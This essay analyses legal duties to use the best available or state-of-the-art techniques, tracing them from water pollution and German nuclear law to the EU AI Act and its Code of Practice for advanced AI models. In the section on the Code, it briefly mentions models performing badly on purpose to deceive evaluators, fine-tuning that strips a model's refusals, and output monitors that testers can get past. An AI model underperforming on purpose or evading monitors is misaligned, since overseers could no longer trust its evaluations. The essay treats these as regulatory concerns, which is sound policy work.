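# Best-available-technology and state-of-the-art mandates for AI safety

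## What a duty to use the best available technique is

A duty to use the best available technique is a legal obligation to reduce a harm as far as the best methods in an industry allow. Legislators base the duty on what engineers can already do, rather than on a set figure for tolerable harm, and firms have to keep up as methods improve. Such duties, called "best-technique duties" here, appear in laws on pollution control, offshore drilling, cybersecurity and product safety. These laws use phrases such as "best available techniques" and "state of the art", which differ in how much they demand. The European Union has recently used the idea in its law on artificial intelligence (AI).

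In AI, the duty addresses a problem caused by competition. A few companies compete to build the most capable models, and each develops its own safety methods. When one company finds a better method, the others do not have to adopt it unless a law requires them to. They also have reasons not to, since the method costs money and mostly protects people who are not their customers.

Suppose a developer learns to filter out training documents that teach certain dangerous skills. On a fixed set of dangerous tasks, its model succeeds at 8% when trained without the filter and 1% when trained with it. The filter adds 2% to the cost of training, or $2 million on a $100 million training run. A rival that doesn't filter saves the $2 million and sells a model that still succeeds at 8% of the tasks. Anyone who wants help with those tasks can use the rival's model, so the first developer's filter protects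 the public less than the test scores suggest.

### Four kinds of rule

A government that wants the rivals to act has several instruments. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort them by when the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules apply while a firm is acting and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance standards apply to the output and require a result, but let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require a firm to study its own risks and write procedures for them. Liability applies last, when a court orders a firm to pay for damage already done.

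The table applies each instrument to two invented rivals. One has done nothing about the dangerous tasks, and the other has already brought its model down to 4% by a different method.

| Rule | Rival whose model succeeds at 8% | Rival whose model succeeds at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Best-technique duty | Must adopt the filter or something that works as well | Must do the same |
| Performance standard with a limit of 5% | Must get down to 5% by any means it likes | Need do nothing |
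| Duty to run a risk-management process | Must examine the hazard, consider remedies, record its decision and follow its own plan | Must do the same |
| Liability after harm | Free to choose; weighs the cost of the filter against the damages it expects to pay | Free to choose; has less to gain from the filter |

The weak point of the performance standard is the 5% limit. Somebody has to decide that a model which succeeds at one dangerous task in twenty is tolerable, which requires some idea of how much real harm each percentage point causes. Once a developer reaches the limit, it has no legal reason to lower the success rate to 1%, even when doing so would be cheap.

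In practice a best-technique duty often takes the form of a number too. The OECD's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) for Preventing and Controlling Industrial Pollution* (2018) describes how American regulators usually turn technology-based requirements into numerical emission limits. They study what good equipment achieves and write that figure into the rule. For the filter, the rule might be "no more than 1%", which looks like a performance standard. But the 1% reflects what a known technique can do and should fall when somebody builds a better filter, while the 5% reflects a judgement about acceptable harm, which a better filter gives no reason to change. "Technique" also covers more than equipment. The EU definition, which the OECD uses, includes how operators design, build, maintain, run and close down an installation. By analogy, a duty to use the filter could extend to who checks its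 output and who has authority to switch it off.

A risk-management duty gives the firm more discretion. Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points at which to control them, set their own limits at those points and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and take samples, but a firm needs no approval before it starts. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to list dangerous skills among its hazards. It could then consider the filter, decide that 2% was too much, write down its reasons and still comply, unless the regulator had some standard for judging that decision a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer think that management-based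 rules work well where firms differ from one another and their output is hard to monitor, which describes AI developers fairly closely. They also concede that "good management" is an ambiguous requirement.

Liability lets the developer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose the filter lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected damage avoided is $10 million, five times the cost of the filter, so a developer certain to pay for any disaster would buy it. Now suppose the victims would have only a one-in-ten chance of proving that this developer's model caused their loss. The developer's expected saving drops to $1 million, which is less than the filter costs, so it does better to skip the filter. Buying the filter saves the developer money only if the chance of proof is above 20%. A company too small to pay $10 billion would have even less reason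 to buy it.

### The origin in water pollution law

The difficulty of proof also pushed American lawmakers towards techniques in the 1970s. The Federal Water Pollution Control Act dated from 1948, and from 1965 its main instrument was the water quality standard, a ceiling on the pollution in a given body of water. Reed (1982), in *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate*, explains that a factory's obligations depended on how its waste affected the waterway. Officials therefore had to start from a polluted river and establish which of the plants along it was to blame.

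Senator Edmund Muskie described the results on 2 November 1971, when he opened the Senate debate on a new law. According to his speech in the Congressional Record's *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971* (1971), only 27 of 54 states and territories had fully approved standards more than four years after the deadline. Only one case had reached court under the enforcement procedure in over two decades. That case, against a Midwestern city, took more than four years to settle. The city then built a treatment plant, but within two years the plant was treating only half of the city's sewage. Officials often did not know what the factories were releasing. When government auditors checked state permit files for 80 industrial plants on one stretch of the Mississippi, they found the amount of waste recorded for only 52.

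Muskie's remedy was to regulate what came out of the pipe. He told the Senate that the administrator could demand the best control technology and "need not search for a precise link between pollution and water quality". He quoted the law professor William Rodgers, who looked forward to the end of two-million-dollar studies on whether a paper-mill waste harms oysters. Rodgers also looked forward to no longer having to prove that the chemical plant next to a fish kill had caused it.

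The Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972 required industrial plants to meet limits that reflected the "best practicable control technology currently available" by July 1977, and the "best available technology economically achievable" by July 1983. Each plant needed a permit stating its own limits. An inspector could compare the plant's discharge with its permit, without assessing the effect on fish. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the new limits made it "unnecessary to work backward from an overpolluted body of water" to the plants responsible.

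The history is weaker evidence for technique-based rules than this account suggests. The Court also blamed the old law's failure on the awkward division of work between federal and state authorities and on slow enforcement procedures. Congress changed those at the same time, so we can't tell from this episode how much the switch to techniques achieved by itself. Later writers have nonetheless defended the switch on similar grounds. Wagner, in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, argues that such standards are easier to issue and enforce than the alternatives, treat competitors alike and adapt well. She also makes the moral argument that firms whose work endangers the public ought to do their best. Her critics reply that the standards are inefficient and freeze technology, and this dispute about innovation matters for AI as well.

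Congress kept the water quality standards as a backstop because plants that each obey their permits can still pollute a river together, but this brought back the old problem of proof. In 2019 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) renewed a San Francisco sewage plant's permit on terms that held the city responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down those terms in *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), reasoning in part that the EPA had no fair way to divide responsibility when several dischargers contribute to the same pollution. The EPA may still impose stricter limits to protect a river, but it must itself work out what each plant has to do.

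### Rare harms from AI

Some AI harms can be clearly traced to one model and one company, and liability and performance standards may work well for those. But for harms that are rare or have never happened, a regulator faces a worse version of the river problem.

Part of the problem is attribution. A person who prepares an attack with the help of AI may have consulted three companies' models, a fourth model that anyone can download and run without leaving records, and a library. An investigator would have to show that the attack would have failed without one of them. The rest of the problem is that there are hardly any disasters to count. Suppose that ten years pass without a certain kind of disaster. If the yearly risk is constant, that record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly risk up to about 26%, because a 26% risk would still produce ten years without a disaster about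 one time in twenty. A regulator who wanted to confirm from disasters alone that the filter had cut the yearly risk from one in a thousand to one in eight thousand would need millennia of records, and developers replace their models long before that.

The dangerous tasks are much easier to count. In 500 attempts, the unfiltered model would succeed about 40 times and the filtered one about 5, too large a difference to be chance. A rule requiring the filter can therefore apply before anyone is hurt, and regulators don't have to establish who caused what. But fewer successes on a test do not necessarily mean fewer disasters in the world. This link was easier for water regulators to check, since they could at least measure the same pollutant at the pipe and in the river.

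Researchers have noticed the parallel with environmental law, although the evidence for it is thin. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored American federal agencies on features that seemed relevant to regulating advanced AI, and the EPA scored clearly highest. Several of the scores are based on counts of words in regulations, and the scoring was meant only to suggest cases for closer study. Their interviews with experts produced a more relevant point, that many EPA rules, such as those on possible carcinogens, already deal with highly uncertain or infrequent risks.

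Regulators also know less than the companies do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks of the most advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly, that developers are best placed to devise safety practices but lack the right incentives, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It concludes that governments should begin mostly with broad principles under close supervision and make them more specific over time. A best-technique duty fits that advice reasonably well, because it can be worded as generally as a principle and still require something as specific as the filter on a given date.

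The EU has already legislated along these lines in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024. The Act has a special category for the most advanced models, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning a model whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. A company that places such a model on the EU market (a "provider") must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") sets out in more detail how providers can meet their duties. Together the two texts combine a risk-management process with a duty to use the best available technique.

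### What a lawmaker has to settle

A duty to "use the best available technique" leaves open, among other things, how high the standard is and who identifies the technique. In the filter example, rivals might have to match the single best developer or only do what most competent developers do, and somebody has to decide whether a technique that adds 20% to the cost of training, instead of 2%, still counts as available. The developer that built the filter knows it best, but may prefer to keep it secret or may exaggerate its effect. Its rivals have an interest in finding fault with it, and a regulator may not have the staff to judge between them.

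The drop from 8% to 1% comes from one company's test of one model on one set of tasks. A lawmaker also has to say how much more evidence the company's rivals can demand before they must pay for the filter themselves.

Updating is harder for an AI developer than for a factory owner, who can often add new equipment to an old plant. A training-data filter has to be applied before training, so a developer that has already trained its model would have to train it again, at a cost of $102 million instead of $2 million. The cost of complying therefore depends heavily on whether a new technique must be used in models already on the market or only in later ones. Checking compliance is also difficult, because nobody can see the filter by looking at the finished model. An inspector has to examine the training data and the records of how staff prepared it, or repeat the test and trust that the developer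 has not trained the model to fail those particular tasks.

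## How legal wording sets the level required

A difference of two or three words in a law may determine whether firms must do what most competent engineers already do or what the latest research shows to be necessary. DVGW, the technical association of Germany's gas and water industry, reports a count of about forty variants of such wording in German law, including "generally accepted rules of architecture" and "new established scientific findings". In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ranked the most common ones on a three-level scale, which some lawyers also apply to EU law.

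### The three levels

The case concerned a fast breeder, a type of nuclear reactor that produces plutonium while it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The authorities issued the first construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if its operator took every precaution necessary in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and the question went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In its decision, the court compared several phrases that tie a legal duty to technical progress.

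Some laws refer to the "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply them, an agency or judge only has to find out what most practising engineers think. Schmitz adds in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that the technique must have proved itself in practice but need not be the best available. German lawyers presume that published technical standards, such as the country's DIN norms, state these rules correctly, though an opponent can try to prove otherwise. A firm can therefore usually show that it complies by pointing to a standard. But majority opinion lags behind the technology, as Germany's Constitutional Court noted.

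A reference to the "state of the art" reduces that lag, since a technique can qualify before most engineers have accepted it. Schmitz concludes that firms must then use at least the best technique available to them. But the facts become harder to establish, because a judge can't settle the matter by counting opinions and may have to decide between experts who disagree.

The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding phrase, the "state of science and technology". Under this standard, the authorities use the latest scientific findings about a danger to decide what precautions are needed, whether or not anyone can build them yet. According to the German environment ministry's page *Constitution and laws*, the court held that the authorities cannot issue a licence if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible. The two weaker phrases do not have this effect. A firm meets the state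 of the art if it does everything engineers can currently do, no matter how dangerous its product remains.

This difference would matter for AI. Suppose a model with the best available filter still succeeds at 1% of dangerous tasks, and researchers agree that 1% is too many. A developer that uses the filter complies with a state-of-the-art clause and can sell the model. Under a clause copied from nuclear law, the developer would have to wait until someone invented something better.

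The Constitutional Court accepted that even the nuclear clause leaves some "residual risk" after every precaution. According to BMUV, the authorities may grant a licence only if they can practically rule out damage to life, health and property. The court added that the worse an accident's consequences, the lower its acceptable probability. It also described scientific knowledge as an approximation that any new experience can correct, so nobody can prove a plant completely safe. In his lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the legal scholar Peter Marburger inferred from this that citizens have no constitutional right to a life without technical risk (Marburger, 1981).

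Somebody therefore still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and the Act left that decision to the executive. Lawmakers often choose a best-technique duty to avoid making it. They largely succeed with the two weaker phrases, because an official can compare a firm's methods with those of other firms. But the strictest phrase still requires the decision, because "necessary" precautions are those that reduce the risk to a level someone has judged acceptable.

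### Why the court allowed open wording

The regional court's objection was serious because, in a democracy, parliament is supposed to decide the questions that most affect people's rights, and "existing scientific knowledge and technology" leaves a lot undecided. The Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could choose to permit nuclear energy, but held that parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act and could leave the technical detail open.

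The court's main reason was that fixed rules would protect people less well. If parliament wrote today's safety measures into the statute, operators could go on using them after engineers had found better ones. The court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to assess safety measures and keep adjusting them. The judges admitted that parliament had left the difficult task of giving the words a definite meaning to the agencies and, when somebody sues, to the courts, and that firms and their neighbours would have to live with some uncertainty about what the law required.

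The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows the danger of writing a law around a specific technology. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, recounts what happened. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote detailed rules for them, with royalties on every machine. Its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The tape recorders never became popular in homes, and MP3 players arrived instead. When the record industry sued the maker of an early player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the player and acknowledged that its ruling would largely destroy the Act. An AI statute that named one particular filter could likewise become outdated as the technology changed.

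The Federal Constitutional Court pointed out a limit of open wording in a later ruling on climate law. The government could not rely on "dynamic protection" to justify parliament leaving matters open, because the difficulty was to bring about new developments, whereas in the nuclear case it had been to keep up with them. The same distinction applies to AI safety. A state-of-the-art clause is useful where developers are already improving a technique and some are slow to adopt it, but it requires very little where nobody has a technique that works.

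### One phrase at several heights

The phrase "state of the art" does not always mean the middle level of the Kalkar scale, partly because of how German terms are translated into English. BMUV's translation, for example, calls the strict nuclear standard the "state-of-the-art of science and technology". The meaning also varies between German laws that use the same German words.

Under the Kalkar decision, a technique could belong to the state of the art without practical confirmation. Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, which deals with air pollution and noise, is stricter. In the translation Schmitz quotes, the term covers advanced processes whose practical suitability seems assured, and officials must give special weight to comparable processes that have already succeeded in operation. A promising technique that nobody has run at full scale would be less likely to qualify under this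 definition.

In cybersecurity the level can drop further. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, tells operators of critical infrastructure that they can determine the state of the art from national and international standards, or from models that have worked in practice. But German lawyers normally treat published standards as evidence of the generally accepted rules, which are one level down. An operator that follows BSI's advice may therefore do no more than the majority does, under a law that was supposed to require more. BSI has a reasonable excuse, because the right measures differ from case to case and no general description would fit them all. EU law gives little help either. *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the state of the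 art without defining it in detail.

Schmitz sees a further risk when industry associations write the standards. They would like the authorities to approve whatever their members regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. The EU's Code for AI models uses both terms, so the difference matters there too.

### A technique that only one laboratory knows

A technique usually moves down the Kalkar scale as it gets older. According to the German IT security association TeleTrusT, which Schmitz quotes, a technique typically starts as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and turns into a generally accepted rule as it spreads. When experts stop recognising it, firms can no longer rely on it.

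This sequence fits firewalls better than AI safety techniques. A security company sells its firewall, so other firms can buy it from a particular date. An AI developer that invents a training-data filter uses it on its own models and may never sell it. The nearest equivalent to a market launch is the day the developer publishes enough detail for others to build their own. Until then, it isn't useful to say that rivals have fallen behind the state of the art, because they have no way to catch up.

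Under product liability law, the level required depends on what could be known. Schmitz explains that under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went into circulation. The test concerns the state of knowledge in general, so being unaware of published research is no defence. If researchers had published a way to reveal a dangerous skill in AI models, a developer that never ran the test could not defend itself by saying it didn't know about the skill.

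A finding in a competitor's private files is different, since it could not have helped anyone else discover the defect. The company that made the finding is in the weakest position. If it discovers the dangerous skill, builds a filter that removes it, and then sells a model without the filter to save $2 million, it can hardly argue that nobody could have known about the defect.

At the strictest level on the Kalkar scale, the authorities can refuse a rival a licence even if it has never heard of the filter. Its model still succeeds at 8% of the dangerous tasks, and if the authorities know about that danger and consider it too great, they don't have to name a technique that would remove it. Under every weaker wording, the rival can defend itself by saying it knew of nothing better, as long as that is true and it has looked.

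### "Techniques", "available" and "best"

EU pollution law defines its terms more carefully. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires industrial plants to meet permit conditions based on "best available techniques" (BAT). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) repeats the directive's definition of each word.

"Techniques" has the broad meaning that the OECD borrowed, which includes how operators run a plant. "Best" means the most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and its definition doesn't consider cost. The words "as a whole" stop a factory from cleaning its air by dumping the same waste in a river. A regulator who used the same wording for AI would have to check that the filter didn't make some other danger worse, for instance by leaving the model unable to recognise a dangerous request.

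The word "available" makes cost part of the standard. A technique is available only if it has been developed on a scale that allows the industry in question to use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. The operator must also have reasonable access to it, though it need not be used or produced in the operator's own country.

The economic viability condition applies to the industry as a whole. If most developers could afford to add 2% to their training costs, a struggling developer could not avoid the requirement by showing that it could not afford the increase. Access, however, depends on the individual operator. Schmitz discusses a tool that a single vendor offers to its competitors on abusive terms, and suggests that such a tool might not be available in the strict sense. This could easily happen in AI if, for example, the filter's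 inventor offered its rivals a licence for $50 million a year. A regulator would then have to decide whether the technique was accessible at that price.

BAT and the state of the art are closely related standards. The Federal Immission Control Act uses both terms, and according to Schmitz, German commentators agree that the state of the art in that Act is at least as demanding as BAT.

Article 32 of the GDPR treats cost differently. It requires organisations that hold personal data to protect it with appropriate measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risks to the people concerned. Because cost is listed separately, Schmitz reasons that it does not affect what counts as the state of the art. On this reading, a technique qualifies once it is on the market, but a firm may argue that in its own case the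 technique would cost too much for the risk involved.

Under the emissions directive, the people who identify BAT weigh the cost once for a whole industry, whereas under Article 32 each organisation weighs it for itself. A regulator who disagrees has to challenge the organisation's reasoning. "Taking into account" is also a weaker instruction than "using". A hospital that considered a new encryption method and rejected it for good reasons has complied with Article 32, and it could comply with a risk-management duty in the same way.

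### Negligence and the tugboat without a radio

American courts have arrived at a similar duty without a statute. A person who fails to take reasonable care is negligent, and judges often look at the customs of a trade to see what care is reasonable, but custom does not always decide the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the tugboat lacked one.

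On the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for leaving out the filter even if none of its rivals used it. The filter costs $2 million and, on the earlier figures, avoids an expected $10 million of damage. But the court would need the $10 million figure or a similar estimate, and a disaster that has never happened has no equivalent of the invoice that a cargo owner can produce.

Kierans and colleagues use the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because a court can consult them when deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer that ignored it might then have to explain why in court, even though no law obliged the developer to follow it.

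The argument is plausible, but a voluntary standard gives a court evidence about reasonable care and does not bind it. In the tugboat case, common practice did not excuse the owner, so compliance with a voluntary framework may not excuse an AI company that left out a cheap and effective precaution. NIST's framework is mainly a guide to managing risks, so it could help a claimant show that a developer never examined a hazard, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the developer should have bought this particular filter.

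### The filter under each wording

The table shows how each wording would apply to the filter at three stages: while its inventor keeps it secret, after the inventor has published it and others have replicated the result, and once most developers use it. The assumptions are that lawmakers have copied each wording into an AI law and that the filter adds 2% to the cost of training.

| Wording | Only the inventor knows it | Published and replicated | Most developers use it |
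|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Nobody has to use it | Nobody has to use it yet | Developers must use it or something as good |
| State of the art | Rivals need not use it | Rivals probably must use it or something as good | Developers must do at least this much, and more if a better technique exists |
| State of science and technology | The authorities may refuse rivals a licence if they consider the danger too great | Developers must use it, and may still be refused a licence if 1% is too dangerous | Same as before |
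| Best available techniques | Rivals need not match it, because they have no access to it | Rivals must match its results if it works at full scale | Developers must match its results |
| A clause like Article 32 GDPR | Rivals need not consider it | Developers must weigh it against its cost and the risk | Same, but a refusal is hard to justify |
| Negligence | A court would hardly blame rivals, but might blame the inventor for leaving it out | A court may blame a developer that leaves it out | Same, and common use counts as evidence against the developer |

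Most disputes would arise in the middle column. Suppose that two university groups replicate the filter on small models that cost $50,000 to train. A lawyer for a rival developer would object that nobody outside the inventor's company has tried it on a model that costs $100 million. The objection is strong under the BAT definition, which requires that the technique exist on a scale the industry can use. It is weaker under a state-of-the-art clause as the Constitutional Court understood it, because practical confirmation is not a condition. The lawyer would not need the objection under the generally accepted rules, because the filter would not yet be generally accepted.

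A higher price would also change the answers. If the filter added 20% to the cost of training, it would cost $20 million and avoid $10 million of expected damage, so the reasoning in the tugboat case would no longer favour it. Whether BAT required the filter would depend on whether the industry could bear the expense, while each developer subject to a clause like Article 32 could argue that the risk did not justify it.

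The price would matter least under the strict nuclear wording. When Marburger gave his lecture, most German lawyers who had considered the point maintained that profitability must not influence the level of safety. He thought this too absolute, because a country's resources are limited and safety demands that ignore cost can shut down services people depend on, such as the energy supply. He agreed that cost should not count where there is clearly a danger, but the line between a danger and a tolerable risk is a matter of degree. A developer facing a $20 million bill would make the same argument, and the authorities could not answer it without deciding how dangerous a model with an 8% success rate is.

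## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

The AI Act does not define "state of the art", so what the phrase requires depends on its context. *Article 55* uses it in only one of its four main duties for providers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article does not apply this standard to mitigation, incident reporting or cybersecurity. It leaves open how good safety mitigations must be and requires only "an adequate level" of cybersecurity protection.

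The word "standardised" complicates even the testing duty. The best test for a dangerous skill may be new and one laboratory's own method, with no agreed protocol. By the time a standards body has written it down, researchers may have a better one. On the Kalkar scale, "standardised" suggests the generally accepted rules, while "state of the art" suggests the next level up. The Act doesn't specify which term prevails when they conflict.

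A weaker version applies to "high-risk AI systems", a separate category that includes software for ranking job applicants. These systems must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. "Generally acknowledged" brings the standard close to the generally accepted rules, since a technique qualifies only once most experts recognise it. "Taking into account" weakens the duty further, as it does in the GDPR. On the same page, the Commission summarises the standard as "the latest developments in AI technology", which would be a much higher level, but says its summaries are not legally binding.

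The European think tank interface explains that legislators left the wording broad on purpose. Broad wording can leave companies unsure what counts as compliance, so the Act gives providers of the most advanced models several ways to show that they comply with Article 55.

The most secure way for a provider to show compliance is to follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice, which carries no such presumption. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate. A provider that follows neither a standard nor an approved code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

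### The Code's definitions

The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to draft the Code. In the glossary of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they defined the terms the Act had left open.

"Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. Like the generally accepted rules of technology, it depends on acceptance by people in the field. But the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations, so best practice could amount to an agreement among a dozen companies about their own conduct. Schmitz's worry about industry associations that write their own standards applies even more strongly here.

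"State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". At least on paper, this standard is higher than the middle level of the Kalkar scale, because it includes research as well as working technology. Unlike the EU definition of best available techniques, it has no condition about cost or access. Taken literally, it could cover a filter that one developer keeps secret, so a regulator would have to interpret it as including some condition of availability.

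If every provider adopted the best evaluation method that any researcher has devised, the definition would also put the state of the art beyond any existing method. Providers would by then accept that method as the best, which would make it best practice, and the state of the art must exceed best practice. The chairs can hardly have intended this, and the AI Office would probably accept the method. The problem arises because the chairs defined the state of the art relative to best practice, which rises whenever providers catch up.

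Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify as state of the art. They infer that providers' practice cannot settle this alone and that the wider expert community must take part. This follows fairly naturally from the wording, since a level "beyond" what providers accept would mean little if only providers could identify it.

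"Appropriate" is the most flexible of the Code's terms. An appropriate measure is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is a best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The word therefore covers everything from the accepted practice of a dozen companies to methods beyond the research frontier. A signatory has to work out where in that range a measure must be, based on its purpose and the size of the risk.

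### Strict duties to measure, looser duties to mitigate

The Code consists of commitments, most of which include "measures" that specify what a signatory will do. The table shows which level the chairs assigned to the main steps.

| Step | Provision | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and keep it current | Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | State of the art at first, "at least" that after updates |
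| Test the model | Measure 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Model how harm could come about | Measure 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Measure 3.4 | At least state of the art |
| Bring out the model's full abilities in tests | Appendix 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Test whether the safety mitigations work | Appendix 3.3 | At least state of the art |
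| Monitor the model after release | Measure 3.5 | Appropriate |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Measure 4.1 | The signatory's own criteria, which it must justify |
| Put safety mitigations in place | Measure 5.1 | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust |
| Protect the model from theft | Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 | Appropriate, with a list of specific measures |

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each risk, the framework normally defines tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, and outlines the mitigations for each tier. The signatory must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

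The testing rules are the strictest part of the Code. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, which experts call "elicitation", as the people likely to misuse it. Suppose a model succeeds at 8% of dangerous tasks when testers ask once, in plain language. It might succeed at 20% if they ask repeatedly, give it a search engine, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little more so that it stops refusing. A malicious user might try any of these methods, so a signatory that used only the simple test would break the Code. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them by performing badly on purpose.

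Evaluations must also be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger. The chairs considered at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The signatory must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. If it searches early and finds none, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

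The requirement is weaker for estimating risk from test results. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art estimation methods, but they may express the result in words alone, and one of the chairs' examples is a score of "moderate". A careless estimate can produce the same score as a careful one, so the AI Office would have to examine the reasoning behind it.

The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. A signatory that could not reduce the risk to that level would have to stop, however good its techniques were, as under the strict clause in German nuclear law. But the German authorities decide how much risk is tolerable, while signatories to the Code write their own criteria. They have to justify these criteria and add a safety margin for problems such as flawed tests and mitigations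 that users evade.

Suppose a signatory's framework treats a success rate above 10% as unacceptable and sets a safety margin of two percentage points, so the measured rate can be no higher than 8%. If the rate is 20%, the signatory must act. It could filter the training data for $2 million, reducing the rate to 3%, or monitor the model's outputs for $500,000, reducing it to 7%. Measure 5.1 lists both techniques as examples of safety mitigations, with data filtering first, but doesn't require any particular one. Mitigations need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attempts to get round them. If the output monitor is robust enough, the signatory can choose it and save $1.5 million, because 7% is within its limit.

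The Code therefore combines two of the instruments that Coglianese and Lazer distinguished. It requires companies to use the best techniques for assessment and holds their mitigations to something closer to a performance standard, though, unusually, each company proposes its own limit. This split resembles Article 55, which also mentions the state of the art only in connection with evaluation, but the Code's chairs may have had other reasons for it.

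The strict duties still put some pressure on the choice of mitigations. Under Appendix 3.3, the signatory must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to check how well its mitigations work, including under attack. If a skilled tester can get past the output monitor in an afternoon, the 7% is meaningless and the signatory has to find something better. Release plans also matter, because anyone who can download a model can run it without the company's monitor, whereas restoring a skill that the model never learned is harder. For a downloadable model, the filter might therefore be the only appropriate choice of the two. For a model that stays on the company's servers, the pressure depends mostly on the limit the company has set, and a limit of 10% would rarely lead it to pay for the filter.

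### What recital (a) adds

The chairs addressed this gap in the introductory recitals. In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" them "to adopt at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced technique can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk.

The sentence is awkward because "often" suggests many exceptions, but only one is given. On a strict reading, every appropriate measure, including safety mitigations, must normally be state of the art, and a signatory may use something simpler only if it is certain to eliminate the risk. The output monitor would fail this test because the model still succeeds at 7% of dangerous tasks, so the signatory would need the filter or something equally good. A company that preferred the monitor would cite "often" to argue that the chairs were describing what usually happens, and that an acceptable risk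 at 7% is another exception.

In EU legislation, recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret unclear provisions, but they don't impose duties. The Code isn't legislation, but its wording makes a similar distinction. Signatories "commit" to the commitments and "will" carry out the measures, but they only "recognise" the recitals. The chairs also repeatedly wrote "at least state-of-the-art" into the measures on assessment but left it out of Measure 5.1. The company's lawyer would treat this omission as deliberate, and it is hard to see how a recital could restore the missing words.

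A regulator could reasonably reply that using the recital to choose between possible meanings of "appropriate" doesn't contradict the measure, because the glossary includes the state of the art among those meanings. Under recital (i), all measures are to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete. Recital (c) supports a less demanding reading for smaller risks, since it requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate.

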